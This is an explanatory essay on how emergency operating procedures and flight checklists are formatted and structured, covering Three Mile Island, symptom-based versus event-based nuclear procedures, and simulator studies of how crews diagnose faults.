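# The Format of Emergency Procedures in Nuclear Power and Aviation

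## Emergency procedures and the people who use them

Emergency procedures are written instructions for returning a failing machine to a safe condition. Nuclear power plants keep them in the control room, and airliners carry them on the flight deck as checklists. A procedure's format is everything except its technical content, including how the writer divides it into steps, whether it appears as text or a diagram, whether it is on paper or a screen, and how the reader finds the right page and keeps track of finished steps. Human factors researchers, who study how equipment and working conditions affect what people do, have asked which formats lead to fewer errors. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made this question much more urgent. Their findings are also relevant to the newer task of approving a plan written by an AI system and then watching the system carry it out.

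Crews work from written procedures because memory is unreliable in an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, gives the reasons in its guidance: some emergencies require many actions, the order of some actions is arbitrary, and others require extensive decision-making. An arbitrary order is hard to recall because nothing in the task suggests the next action.

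### What counts as an emergency procedure

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling long after shutdown. Automatic systems respond first. The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading such as pressure passes a preset value, called a set point. Engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling pumps, start the same way.

The NRC used these set points to define emergency operating procedures (EOPs). Its 1982 guidelines, quoted in *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989), describe EOPs as "plant procedures that direct operators' actions necessary to mitigate the consequences" of accidents and transients (disturbances of steady operation) in which readings have passed the set points of either automatic system or "other established limits". A crew therefore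 takes out its EOPs when a measured value passes a limit, whether or not anyone yet knows why.

The NRC treats alarm procedures, which guide the response to plant alarms, as a separate type from EOPs. For the worst accidents, plants have severe accident management guidelines. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), these apply once core damage has begun. They are much less specific than EOPs and assume that engineers are available to advise on trade-offs, whereas control-room staff can begin an EOP immediately. Operators can stay within the EOPs even after a total loss of alternating-current power, as long as they can monitor reactor pressure and water level and both remain in an acceptable range.

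The aviation counterpart of the EOP is the non-normal checklist, which lists the steps a flight crew follows after a failure, such as the loss of a hydraulic system, or in an abnormal situation, such as a landing on water. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, distinguishes it from the normal checklist, which crews use at fixed points on every flight. Pilots usually carry out the normal procedure from memory and then run the normal checklist to confirm the key settings. They have not memorised most non-normal procedures, so they act as they read. A few non-normal checklists begin with memory items, which the crew performs at once and then confirms against the text. If the crew misses a line on a non-normal checklist, the action may therefore never happen, whereas a missed line on a normal checklist removes a second chance to catch an omission.

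### Who reads and who acts

In an American control room, one person directs the response from the written procedure while others work the controls and report what they see. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, describes a typical crew, though titles and local rules differ between utilities. The unit supervisor commands the reactor unit and, according to NRC training slides, "gives orders to crew during abnormal or emergency operation". Two licensed operators usually stand at the panels. One, the operator at the controls, watches the reactor and makes routine adjustments. The other, the balance-of-plant operator, handles work that would distract the first. Other operators outside the control room open valves and check equipment by hand. A shift manager, who ranks above the supervisor, is responsible for the whole plant and declares the emergency.

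The NRC required the post of shift technical advisor after Three Mile Island so that each shift would include someone with expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics. The advisor assesses the situation independently of the crew and does not operate the controls. This second assessment is useful because the supervisor is busy with the procedure and the operators are busy with the panels.

In three-part communication, the supervisor reads out an instruction, the operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. Operators also report readings in a fixed order, giving the name of the quantity, its value, the units and the trend. Most utilities add a peer check, in which a second operator agrees to an action before the first performs it. According to the NRC manual, a proper peer check includes making sure that the colleague is on the right step. These habits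 catch many errors in hearing and carrying out instructions. They protect less well against a supervisor misreading the procedure, because the operator can accurately repeat a wrong instruction.

An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. One flies the aircraft while the other works the checklist, and either may take either role. Boorman describes how this arrangement failed on a DC-9 approaching Houston in 1996. The first officer was flying, and the captain, who was running the approach checklist, skipped the line that sets the hydraulic pumps to high flow. The flaps and landing gear need that setting to work normally, and neither extended as it should. The aircraft came in far too fast and warnings sounded, but the pilots were too absorbed in controlling it to work out what the warnings meant, and there was no third person on the flight deck to stand back from the task.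 Nobody called for the landing checklist. The captain finally took over and landed with the wheels up, and the passengers and crew evacuated safely.

### The parts of a procedure

Ordinary paragraphs work poorly for instructions. Barnes and colleagues cite a 1975 finding by Kammann that readers understood complex instructions written as prose only two-thirds of the time. Procedure writers therefore break the text into standard parts. The following procedure is invented and far simpler than a real one, but it contains most of these parts.

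Begin when the water level in the reactor vessel falls below 3 metres.

1. Is the supply tank more than 20 per cent full? If yes, go to step 3. If no, go to step 2.
2. Connect the reserve tank, using Procedure 12. Then return to step 3.
3. Caution: pump A overheats if it runs dry. Start pump A.
4. From now on, if the supply tank falls below 10 per cent, stop pump A.
5. Open valve 7.

The opening line is the entry condition, the situation in which the crew should start the procedure. "Open valve 7" is an action step. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler's *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures* describes the basic form of such a step as a verb and a direct object. The question about the supply tank is a decision step, and the two routes from it are branches. The mention of Procedure 12 is a cross-reference. The reader has to leave the page, do something elsewhere and,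 in this case, remember to come back. A caution warns of possible harm, and the reader needs it before acting. A note, which the example lacks, gives supplementary information.

Step 4 is a continuing step, meaning it still applies after the reader has moved past it. Someone keeps watching the tank while the crew goes on to valve 7. Real procedures may have several continuing steps in effect at once, and a reader who works strictly down the page will find no later reminder of them.

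### Errors that format can affect

A procedure can fail its users in seven ways that depend at least partly on its format.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong procedure | A pilot opens the checklist for the left hydraulic system when the right one has failed |
| Skipping a step | An operator turns two pages at once and never starts a pump |
| Misreading a condition | A supervisor reads "pressure low and level low" as if either were enough |
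| Taking the wrong branch | A crew answers a question correctly, then carries out the steps for the opposite answer |
| Losing one's place | A pilot breaks off for a radio call and resumes three lines too far down |
| Confirming something that is not so | A pilot answers "set" while the switch is in the wrong position |
| Following a procedure that does not fit | A crew performs a step that undoes a repair it has just made |

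Boorman compiled a more detailed list of fifteen ways crews go wrong with paper checklists, drawing on accidents and incidents, published research and observation of training. Most fall under the first six headings above. For instance, forgetting an item the crew had put off until later in the flight is a form of skipping. A few, such as a page too dimly lit to read, are conditions that make the other errors more likely.

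Crews can skip a whole checklist as easily as a single line. At Detroit in 1987, an MD-80 crew distracted by communication and navigation errors while taxiing missed the taxi checklist and went on to the next one. Only the missed checklist contained the item for setting the flaps. A warning system that should have caught the omission did not work, and the crash after take-off killed 156 people. The first officer had read the next checklist as required, but nothing on it would have shown him that the crew had missed an earlier one.

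The last error in the table is the only one a crew makes by following the procedure. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, staged such a case in a training simulator. The crews had lost and then restored the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. The EOPs then directed them back to an earlier procedure, some of whose steps would have cut off the supply again. Most crews noticed the problem and skipped those steps. An observer who counted every departure from the text as an error would have marked these crews down, so any error count in this field needs to be checked against the researchers' definition of an error.

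To notice a misfit, a crew needs situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish awareness of one's place in the procedures, of whether the procedures suit the goal, and of the overall state of the plant. A format may support one of these at the expense of another. For example, an operator whose current step is always marked can know his exact place in a procedure but have little idea whether it is the right procedure. Roth and colleagues use the related term "situation assessment" for constructing an explanation of what the plant is doing. This is broader than diagnosis because operators must also recognise when an odd reading is the normal result of their own actions.

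### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about format comes from full simulators with licensed crews, laboratory tasks with students, accident analysis and expert estimates. The simulator studies come closest to the real task. Roth and colleagues analysed videotape and partial transcripts of 38 cases at two plants, with crews of four or five people. Such a study can show how trained people use real procedures and where they depart from them, but it is poorly suited to measuring rare errors. If forty crews each perform a step once and none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be up to about 7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.07. Simulator time is also scarce, and a study that runs every crew with the same procedures cannot separate the effect of their format from that of training or the difficulty of the event.

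Students are easier to recruit in large numbers than professionals, and a laboratory task lets the researcher change one feature of the format while holding the rest constant, but the results may not carry over to professionals. To address this, the NRC ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalysed three of the agency's studies, including one with 71 students and another with 18 operators, to argue that novices can stand in for experts. The comparison concerned workload, the demand that a task places on a person, rather than the mistakes each group makes. Student results are most useful for simple acts of reading, such as finding the right line or interpreting a condition that contains "and" and "or", because students lack the plant experience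 that operators can draw on when a procedure stops making sense.

Accidents show which errors have mattered, but studying them involves a good deal of guesswork. Boorman tried to estimate how many past accidents a different kind of checklist would have prevented. Of several hundred accidents between late 1978 and 2001, 81 were studied closely. For each one, two analysts estimated the probability Pₑ that a checklist error had occurred and the probability Pᵥ that the new checklist would then have prevented the accident. Each accident counted as Pₑ × Pᵥ of an accident prevented, so values of 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.3. Pₑ was 1 for a clearly documented error, between 0.40 and 0.75 for a probable one, and 0 when another explanation was equally plausible. Both analysts worked for Boeing, which made the new checklist, and Boorman acknowledges that they were not unbiased and that no experiment had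 verified their estimates. Accident files also leave out flights on which a crew made the same error and landed safely, so they cannot give an error rate.

When no counts of human error are available, experts estimate how often it occurs. They usually give a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. A value of 0.01 means one expected failure in a hundred attempts under the stated conditions. Engineers need these numbers to calculate the risk of a whole plant, but a precise-looking figure may rest on judgement alone. Design advice can also lack firm evidence. Barnes and colleagues surveyed the literature, studied existing flowcharts and interviewed the people who made them, but still asked readers to treat their recommendations as hypotheses because so little experimental work on flowchart procedures existed. O'Hara and colleagues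 met a similar problem with on-screen procedures. Many studies gave too little detail to judge how far the results applied elsewhere, and the better-documented ones had possible methodological flaws.

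## Event-based and symptom-based procedures

An event-based procedure covers one cause, such as a broken steam pipe, and the crew must identify that cause before choosing the procedure. A crew can start a symptom-based procedure without identifying the cause. They enter it because of what the instruments show, such as a low water level in the reactor, and use further readings to decide which steps come next. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry generally wrote event-based emergency operating procedures. Afterwards it added symptom-based ones, in designs that differ between countries and reactor types.

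The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened experts to compare these designs. Its *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) distinguishes four approaches according to what guides the crew's actions.

| Approach | What the crew goes by | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event-oriented | The cause | A steam pipe has broken, so use the steam-pipe procedure |
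| Symptom-oriented | Each reading separately | The water level is low, so raise it |
| Function-oriented | All the readings for one safety function | Temperature and water level together show that core cooling is failing, so restore it |
| State-oriented | All the readings for all the safety functions | The plant as a whole is in state C, so use strategy C |

The IAEA regards the symptom-, function- and state-oriented approaches as very similar, because all three use continuously observed readings and differ mainly in how far they combine them. "Symptom-based" is therefore a convenient name for all three.

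### The argument for symptoms

The argument starts from the premise, true almost by definition, that an event-based procedure helps only after a correct diagnosis. Under the older approach, the crew first decided which event on a list could explain the main readings, then followed the actions for that event in order. If they chose wrongly, they could carry out every step perfectly and still be responding to the wrong accident. The crew did not always have to make the diagnosis themselves. The IAEA describes one plant design in which electronic circuits made it by lighting one of a set of lamps, each belonging to an event-specific procedure. The designers cross-connected the circuits so that only one lamp could light at a time. The crew then relied on the designers' logic for the diagnosis.

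The second premise is that diagnosis under stress is unreliable. Different faults can produce similar readings, many alarms may sound at once, and automatic systems change the readings while the crew is trying to interpret them. The IAEA lists diagnostic error as one of its two main reasons for the new procedures. It refers to plant experience and simulator tests but reports no error rate. The simulator studies that examine diagnosis directly came later.

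The IAEA's other main reason is that real accidents can combine failures in ways that no procedure covers. Writers of event-based procedures worked from the plant's safety report, which mostly analysed single initiating events. They could add combinations, but twenty possible failures make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In the design with the lamps, breaks in the steam and feedwater pipes alone accounted for 20 entry signals leading to 11 procedures. One signal indicated a leak in the main steam line at the third steam generator, inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor), combined with a broken tube.

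The last premise is that maintaining the critical safety functions protects the plant whatever the cause of the emergency. The IAEA's list includes stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, maintaining the amount and pressure of the cooling water, and maintaining a heat sink. These all serve the main function of containing radioactive material. A crew that sees core cooling failing can start another pump without knowing why the first source of water was lost.

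The premise holds only if the instruments show the status of each function unambiguously and an action that restores one function has little effect on the others. The IAEA states both requirements, but the second is hard to meet in full. For example, when a steam generator tube has broken, pumping water into the reactor keeps the core covered but also maintains the pressure that drives the leak. The IAEA accepts that an action to protect a safety function "need not be an optimum response". The argument therefore justifies protecting the plant before the diagnosis is complete, but the diagnosis still matters because the best remedy may depend on the cause.

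### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, controls the pressure, and a relief valve lets steam out if the pressure rises too far. On 28 March 1979 the plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down and the relief valve opened, as designed, but the valve then failed to close.

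A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held.

Emergency pumps had started automatically to inject water into the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, which was high even though the reactor was losing water. They had learned in training to hold that level within limits and to avoid "going solid", which means filling the system completely with water and losing the cushion of steam. They inferred from the high level that the system had too much water and, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute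 to less than 100.

Their procedures did little to correct the mistake. The crew had to recognise that a relief valve was stuck open to choose the right emergency procedure, and even that procedure left out the most important consequence of this failure. The commission found that it did not state that the plant would go on losing coolant unless the crew closed a second valve, called the block valve.

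In a study commissioned by the NRC, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident, by which time the core was becoming uncovered. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty that day walk through their actions. The plant's loss-of-coolant procedure had serious faults of content and format. It was unclear which procedure applied to which situation, and instructions seldom described how the plant should respond to an action. The procedures gave very poor guidance on how to recognise the valve failure and when to override the automatic injection. Malone and colleagues concluded that the procedures failed mainly because they offered no systematic method of diagnosis. They attributed the crew's errors to equipment design,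 the presentation of information, procedures and training, rather than to the operators' own deficiencies.

The President's Commission took a similar view. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think "operator error" explained the fundamental causes.

Three Mile Island supports the premise that crews can misdiagnose an accident, but it is a poor test of event-based structure alone. Malone and colleagues calculated that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Simulator practice made up only 5 per cent of training time. A better event-based procedure, with a clear warning about the block valve, might also have helped. The same misleading signs had already appeared at Davis-Besse in 1977. BTW Media recounts that a relief valve stuck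 open, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interrupted the injection. They then closed the block valve, and the core was not damaged.

A later step reproduced by the IAEA shows how a symptom-based instruction can guard against this error. Before stopping the injection, the crew checks four conditions:

- The pressure in the reactor system is above 2,000 pounds per square inch and rising.
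- The pressuriser level is above a set value.
- The water is far enough below its boiling point.
- The steam generators can remove heat.

If any of these is untrue, the injection continues. At Three Mile Island the pressuriser level was high but the pressure had fallen, so a crew following this step should have left the pumps running, even if they did not know about the valve.

### The redesigned procedures

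Most of the new American procedures began as generic guidelines from groups of reactor owners and manufacturers, which each plant adapted to its own equipment. Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*, a company page, dates Revision 1 of its Emergency Response Guidelines to 1983. Northern States Power Company's *Emergency Operating Procedures Generation Package* (1983) shows that the company was already planning to draft new procedures for its Prairie Island reactors from a version of the guidelines dated July 1982.

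In the Westinghouse design, a crew starts with the same entry procedure, E-0, after almost any serious disturbance. It applies when the reactor has shut down automatically or the emergency injection has started. The crew first confirms that the automatic systems have worked and corrects any that have not. These checks are much the same for many accidents, so the crew can begin them before diagnosing the accident. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, by Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, describes a similar entry procedure for a research reactor in Idaho. It is meant to limit damage, bring the plant to an initial stable condition and gather the readings the crew needs to choose the next procedure.

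The diagnostic steps that follow are questions about readings, and a positive answer to one leads to a recovery procedure. For example, rising water in one steam generator together with radiation on its steam side leads to the procedure for a broken tube. The text lists these signs, so the crew does not have to think of a broken tube unprompted. NRC records from 1987 also include a separate procedure, "Rediagnosis", for reconsidering the first diagnosis.

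Recovery procedures deal with recognised events. An index in the NRC's files for the Indian Point 2 plant lists E-1 for a loss of reactor or secondary coolant, E-2 for a faulted steam generator and E-3 for a broken steam generator tube. Supplementary procedures cover later stages, such as cooling down the plant. Contingency procedures cover worse cases, including a loss of all alternating-current power.

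While the crew works through these procedures, a staff member who is not operating the controls, such as the shift technical advisor, monitors the critical safety functions with a set of status trees. Each tree is a short sequence of questions about plant readings for assessing one function. If the function is sound, the staff member moves to the next tree, returning to the first after completing the last.

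Colours show how serious the verdict is. *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, a set of unsigned study notes for one American plant, lists red, purple and yellow as the colours that lead to action. Core cooling is rated red, for example, when the main circulation pumps are off, the five hottest thermometers above the core read over 700°F (371°C) and the full-range water-level instrument shows 39 per cent or less, regardless of what caused the overheating.

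A serious status-tree result sends the crew to a function-restoration procedure. According to the IAEA, the crew then suspends any event-specific recovery until the function is safe again. Afterwards they make a new diagnosis and may return to the same recovery procedure or choose another. This priority rule is a second line of defence if the crew has chosen the wrong recovery procedure, because the damage to a safety function should eventually show up in a status tree and cause them to leave that procedure.

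Westinghouse's complete set of procedures is a hybrid, although the company calls it symptom-based. Plant readings determine when the crew enters the procedures and can override everything else, but much of the recovery is still organised by event. The IAEA recommended this combination because an event-based procedure can contain the best actions for a known accident, and a symptom-based one can cover accidents that nobody diagnosed or foresaw. It also warned that the two kinds of procedure may contradict each other. When they do, function restoration takes priority, but the crew still has to judge whether the instruction fits. Massaiu, a human factors researcher, argues that symptom-based procedures reduce the effort of identifying a disturbance but still leave operators with higher-level thinking to do.

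### A broken steam generator tube

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks from the high-pressure side into the steam side and may escape to the atmosphere through the valves on the steam lines. The crew has to find the affected generator, close it off, cool the reactor using the other generators, lower the reactor pressure until the leak stops, and then end the emergency injection.

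In the IAEA's event-based design with lamps, electronic circuits detect the pattern of signals from a broken tube and light the lamp for that event. The crew opens the matching procedure and can start dealing with the leak almost at once. A separate entry covers a broken tube combined with the loss of the plant's outside electricity supply. Further entries cover a break during start-up or cool-down, one for each of the four steam generators. A broken tube and a broken steam pipe together come under steam-pipe breaks instead. The design is fast when the event is on the list and the circuits have classified it correctly, but a combination the designers left out has no lamp of its own.

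The IAEA's symptom-based example for another pressurised-water plant begins with a common procedure after the reactor shuts down. The crew then deals with any of the following conditions that are present, one at a time and in this order:

1. The cooling water is too close to boiling.
2. Too little heat is passing from the reactor to a steam generator.
3. Too much heat is passing to the steam generators.
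4. A steam generator tube has broken.

If the leak has brought the reactor water close to boiling, the crew first restores the margin below boiling and then deals with the tube. Their early actions would be useful even if they still thought a pipe had broken somewhere else. Once the plant is stable, its condition determines which cool-down procedure they use. Even this set has a procedure named after the broken tube, because stopping that leak requires actions that are not in the general instructions for heat and pressure.

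A crew using the Westinghouse set goes from E-0 through the diagnostic questions to E-3. The Ginna plant's version, *E-3 Steam Generator Tube Rupture*, covers the case where the crew knows a tube has broken but cannot yet tell in which generator. They continue with steps 10 to 16, then do steps 3 to 9 once they have identified the generator. This saves time, but they must remember to go back to the seven earlier steps. If they cannot isolate the generator, or the pressure does not fall as expected, they move to a contingency procedure. If the recovery goes well, they choose one of three ways to cool down.

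*EOP-SGTR-1 — Steam Generator Tube Rupture*, another set of unsigned study notes, describes a training scenario with a leak of 650 gallons (about 2,500 litres) a minute. The crew identifies the affected generator, raises the pressure setting of its relief valve and closes eight other valves, one of which a colleague has to shut by hand. They then look up a target temperature in a table and cool the reactor as fast as they can with the remaining generators. E-3 resembles the event-based procedure in that its steps are specific to one fault. It differs mainly in how the crew reaches it and what can interrupt it.

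Designers have also kept some shortcuts to procedures for specific events. In one plant design, high radiation in a steam line sends the crew directly to the tube-rupture procedure if the reactor has not yet tripped. The crew returns to the general shutdown procedure as soon as the reactor trips. An NRC list for another plant shows an off-normal instruction for a tube leak, separate from the emergency procedures for a rupture.

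### Boiling-water reactors and the French approach

A boiling-water reactor produces steam in the reactor vessel, so it has no steam generator tubes to break. The American guidelines for these reactors rely less on named events than the Westinghouse set. They organise the response around the quantities the crew must control, chiefly the reactor's water level, pressure and power, and the conditions in the containment.

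An IAEA example for a boiling-water reactor shows the difference. If the crew cannot keep the water in the reactor vessel above 13 inches on the level scale, they go to "Level Control". Every five minutes they also check the temperature and pressure in the containment and the temperature and level of its water pool. If any reading is outside its range, they go to "Containment Control". Neither procedure title names a cause. Both problems may exist at once, so a crew may have to control several quantities together. This is one reason these plants use large side-by-side flowcharts. A crew at a Westinghouse plant normally follows one recovery procedure while a colleague monitors the safety functions.

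However, the type of reactor does not determine the structure. The IAEA also describes an event-based boiling-water design in which a lamp shows which group of protection signals has tripped. Many disturbances trip more than one group, so the crew uses the first applicable procedure on a ranked list that runs from a high-energy pipe break inside the containment down to a simple reactor trip.

French engineers went furthest in combining readings. Their state-oriented approach assumes that an unlimited number of failure combinations can lead to only a limited number of physical states. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report by the reactor builder and the French electricity company for a design intended for Britain, groups the readings into six state functions:

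- control of the chain reaction
- the amount of water in the reactor system
- removal of heat from the reactor system
- the integrity of the steam generators
- the amount of water in the steam generators
- the integrity of the containment

The combined condition of these six functions determines the strategy. Even if each function could only be sound or degraded, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. AREVA NP and EDF specify eight strategies for accidents that begin with the reactor system closed, so many combinations share a strategy. One strategy covers a broken steam generator tube, even if the same generator is also leaking on the steam side. An event-based set of procedures may treat a broken tube with such a leak as a separate accident.

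The crew keeps reassessing the plant's state while it acts. If the plant's condition worsens, or an earlier action turns out to be wrong, the new readings can lead to a different strategy. The Westinghouse design also allows for this, but it uses separate status trees that interrupt a recovery procedure, whereas the French design makes reassessment part of choosing the recovery. In the British version, a computer continuously diagnoses the plant's state, displays the recommended strategy and sounds an alarm when the recommendation changes. Operators can open a page showing the logic behind the recommendation.

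AREVA NP and EDF argue that this loop helps crews recover from mistaken actions. They made this argument in their application for approval of the design, before its detailed operating instructions existed. They also cite experience at existing French plants, which is more relevant to how crews perform than the design's logic alone.

### The costs of starting from symptoms

The most obvious disadvantage is a longer route to the specific remedy. With a correct diagnosis, an event-based procedure can take the crew straight to the leaking steam generator. In the Westinghouse set, the crew first completes the common checks and diagnostic questions, then continues into E-3, which is 42 pages long at Ginna. Cool-down and contingency procedures come after it. According to the NRC list, one plant's 1992 procedures took 27 pages for one of the cool-down methods and 38 and 44 pages for two of the contingencies.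 A crew does not perform every line, but someone has to find the right route through the procedures.

Analysts at one American plant had assumed that a crew could diagnose a broken tube and isolate the steam generator within thirty minutes. When a tube broke at Ginna in January 1982, stopping the leak appears to have taken longer. Westinghouse had not yet issued Revision 1 of its guidelines, so the delay is weak evidence about the new structure, but it does show why a few extra minutes of checking are a real drawback.

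More branches also give a crew more chances to make a mistake. In a hypothetical case, suppose a crew must answer ten questions to reach the right procedure, with an independent 1 per cent chance of an error on each. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the same crew could identify the event correctly 95 per cent of the time, the event-based route would have the lower error rate. This calculation leaves out the chance to recover. An error is less dangerous if later readings expose it, so a symptom-based set depends heavily on its repeated checks.

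Some failures are so distinctive or urgent that a general procedure makes little sense. The IAEA therefore keeps special procedures for cases such as a total loss of alternating-current power or a reactor's failure to shut down. Crews start these procedures as soon as the failure is evident, much as pilots turn to a dedicated checklist for smoke or an engine failure.

Concentrating on a few safety functions can also hide differences between accidents. An early engineering review, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I*, judged that the new approaches could in theory produce effective guidelines, but raised the concern that different accidents with similar symptoms might lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. For example, a broken steam generator tube and a broken pipe both drain the reactor system, but only the broken tube requires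 the crew to isolate a steam generator. The companion study of Westinghouse plants, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II*, could not resolve this concern for the full hybrid because the details of the function-restoration guidelines were not yet complete.

The structure also requires that someone be free to watch the safety functions and that the instruments measure them reliably under accident conditions. Crews must practise abandoning a recovery procedure at the right moment, and the IAEA says this requires a simulator that closely reproduces the plant.

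The IAEA does not report a trial in which comparable crews handled the same accidents with each kind of procedure. It supports the hybrid with engineering argument, plant experience and unspecified simulator tests. This evidence is good reason to keep a check on the safety functions when the diagnosis might be wrong, but it does not show how many errors the change prevents or how much time it adds.

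## Whether crews still have to diagnose

The owners' group for Westinghouse reactors defines diagnosis as directing the operator to the right guidance, which "does not require identification of the cause". Massaiu (2016) quotes and disputes this definition in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*. In simulator studies in the United States and Norway, crews using symptom-based procedures still tried to work out what was wrong, and in several events the outcome depended on whether they were right.

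### The American study

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis wanted to know whether crews need to do more than read and carry out each step. Roth and Mumaw worked for Westinghouse, which had developed the guidelines, and Lewis worked for the NRC. They ran simulated emergencies during regular refresher training at two pressurised-water plants. Some crews were working shifts, and others were office staff keeping up their licences. The researchers looked for actions and remarks that the current step did not call for, and took these as evidence that the crew was interpreting the plant's condition or planning ahead.

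Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies.

| Emergency | Plant | Cases | What the crew had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak that bursts a pipe | 1 | 11 | Where the leak was |
| Leak that breaks a heat exchanger | 2 | 9 | Where two connected leaks were, usually without the relevant procedure |
| Loss of feedwater, never restored | 1 | 8 | That a relief valve was leaking, and whether to start emergency injection |
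| Loss of feedwater, later restored | 2 | 10 | That a relief valve was leaking, and which later steps no longer fitted |

### A leak that looked like another accident

Both leaks began when reactor water entered the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve sent the water to a tank inside the containment. The tank burst and set off radiation alarms in the containment, just as an ordinary pipe break there would have. The procedures therefore led most crews to E-1, the recovery procedure for such a break.

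In the burst-pipe version, a step in E-1 required crews to identify and isolate the leak but did not explain how. Eight of the 11 crews reached a specific explanation that fitted all the symptoms. Two crews believed they had two unrelated leaks, and one had only a vague idea of a problem in the low-pressure system. All 11 consulted piping diagrams. Four opened the special procedure for this kind of leak, although no step called for it.

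How soon crews identified the fault depended largely on whether they noticed one early alarm, which signalled high pressure in the low-pressure system. Five crews noticed it and checked the related instruments, and four of them soon recognised the fault. Of the six crews that missed it, four identified the fault only after a call from an instructor playing a worker elsewhere in the plant.

The other two crews received no such call, and one never found the faulty system. The other worked backwards from the burst tank. They first suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps and closed some valves to test this, but the pressure kept falling. A printout of past alarms then showed them the one they had missed. About 44 minutes after the reactor shut down, they were ready to isolate the low-pressure system.

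The heat-exchanger version tested whether crews could manage when they could not reach the right procedure. E-1 at this plant contained a link to the special leak procedure, but crews could use it only if there was radiation in the auxiliary building, outside the containment, when they reached a certain step. The researchers timed the event so that the radiation usually appeared later, and the rules gave crews no reason to go back to that step. Only one of the nine crews met the condition.

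The researchers had also suppressed the early alarm, but all nine crews eventually found the problem in the low-pressure system. Five had realised the break was unusual because the containment readings were too mild for the amount of water the reactor was losing. At least seven isolated the broken heat exchanger. One crew did not, apparently because the supervisor thought equipment listed as out of service was already isolated. A colleague had seen the tank burst but had not told him.

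Crews also needed to understand the plant to find their way through the procedures. One crew stopped some injection pumps as directed, and the pressure fell. They were then directed back to a step for restarting the pumps, which raised the pressure, and then to stop them again. Because the pumps were only just making up for the leak, this could have gone on indefinitely. The shift technical advisor saw the problem and suggested leaving the pumps off so that the crew could reach the cool-down procedure. Another crew noticed that the text mistakenly directed crews to the procedure for a broken steam generator tube when they had found no radiation in the steam lines. The supervisor refused to switch to that procedure.

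Even a simple question about a reading could require a diagnosis. E-1 asked whether steam generator pressure was "stable or increasing", and a "no" sent the crew back to step 1. The question was meant to detect a broken steam or feedwater pipe, but deliberate cooling also lowers the pressure, and crews learn in training to answer "yes" in that case. To answer correctly when the pressure was falling, they therefore had to know why. In the two leak versions, 12 crews reached this question with the pressure falling, and nine counted it as stable.

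Looking for the cause did not have to delay the response. In the leak runs, six crews split up, with some members looking for the leak while the others continued with the procedures. They reached the cool-down stage in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose how to organise themselves, so the faster ones may simply have been more capable.

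### A leaking relief valve

In the other emergency, crews lost all the water feeding the steam generators. While they tried to restore it, the procedure required them to open a pressuriser relief valve to lower the reactor pressure and then close it. The valve then leaked although its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. No step in the procedure helped them find the leak. At first the level and pressure in the pressuriser fell, which the cooling could explain. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling, a sign that steam was escaping from the top.

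When the feedwater never returned, five of the eight crews identified the leak, and four of them closed the block valve behind the relief valve. One crew looked for a single explanation for all the readings and, according to Roth and colleagues, stopped the leak before the relief tank burst. Another crew saw the same symptoms but treated them as separate problems, and the pressuriser filled, the tank burst, and radioactive water escaped into the containment.

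These crews also had to decide whether to start emergency injection. An earlier step had blocked its automatic start, and a caution said that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Injection would help the reactor but could delay the return of feedwater. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they had believed they could not act until an explicit criterion was met, such as a reactor-vessel level of 40 per cent. Only one crew had decided to start the injection. The runs ended well before the level reached 40 per cent, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited.

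At the other plant, crews did restore the feedwater, and all eight that went back to the earlier procedure skipped the step that would have cut it off again. The next decision, whether to start emergency injection, was harder. The procedure called for it if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch (126 bar). Seven crews reached this step with the pressure below the limit, and all seven declined to inject because they attributed the low pressure to the cooling. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking.

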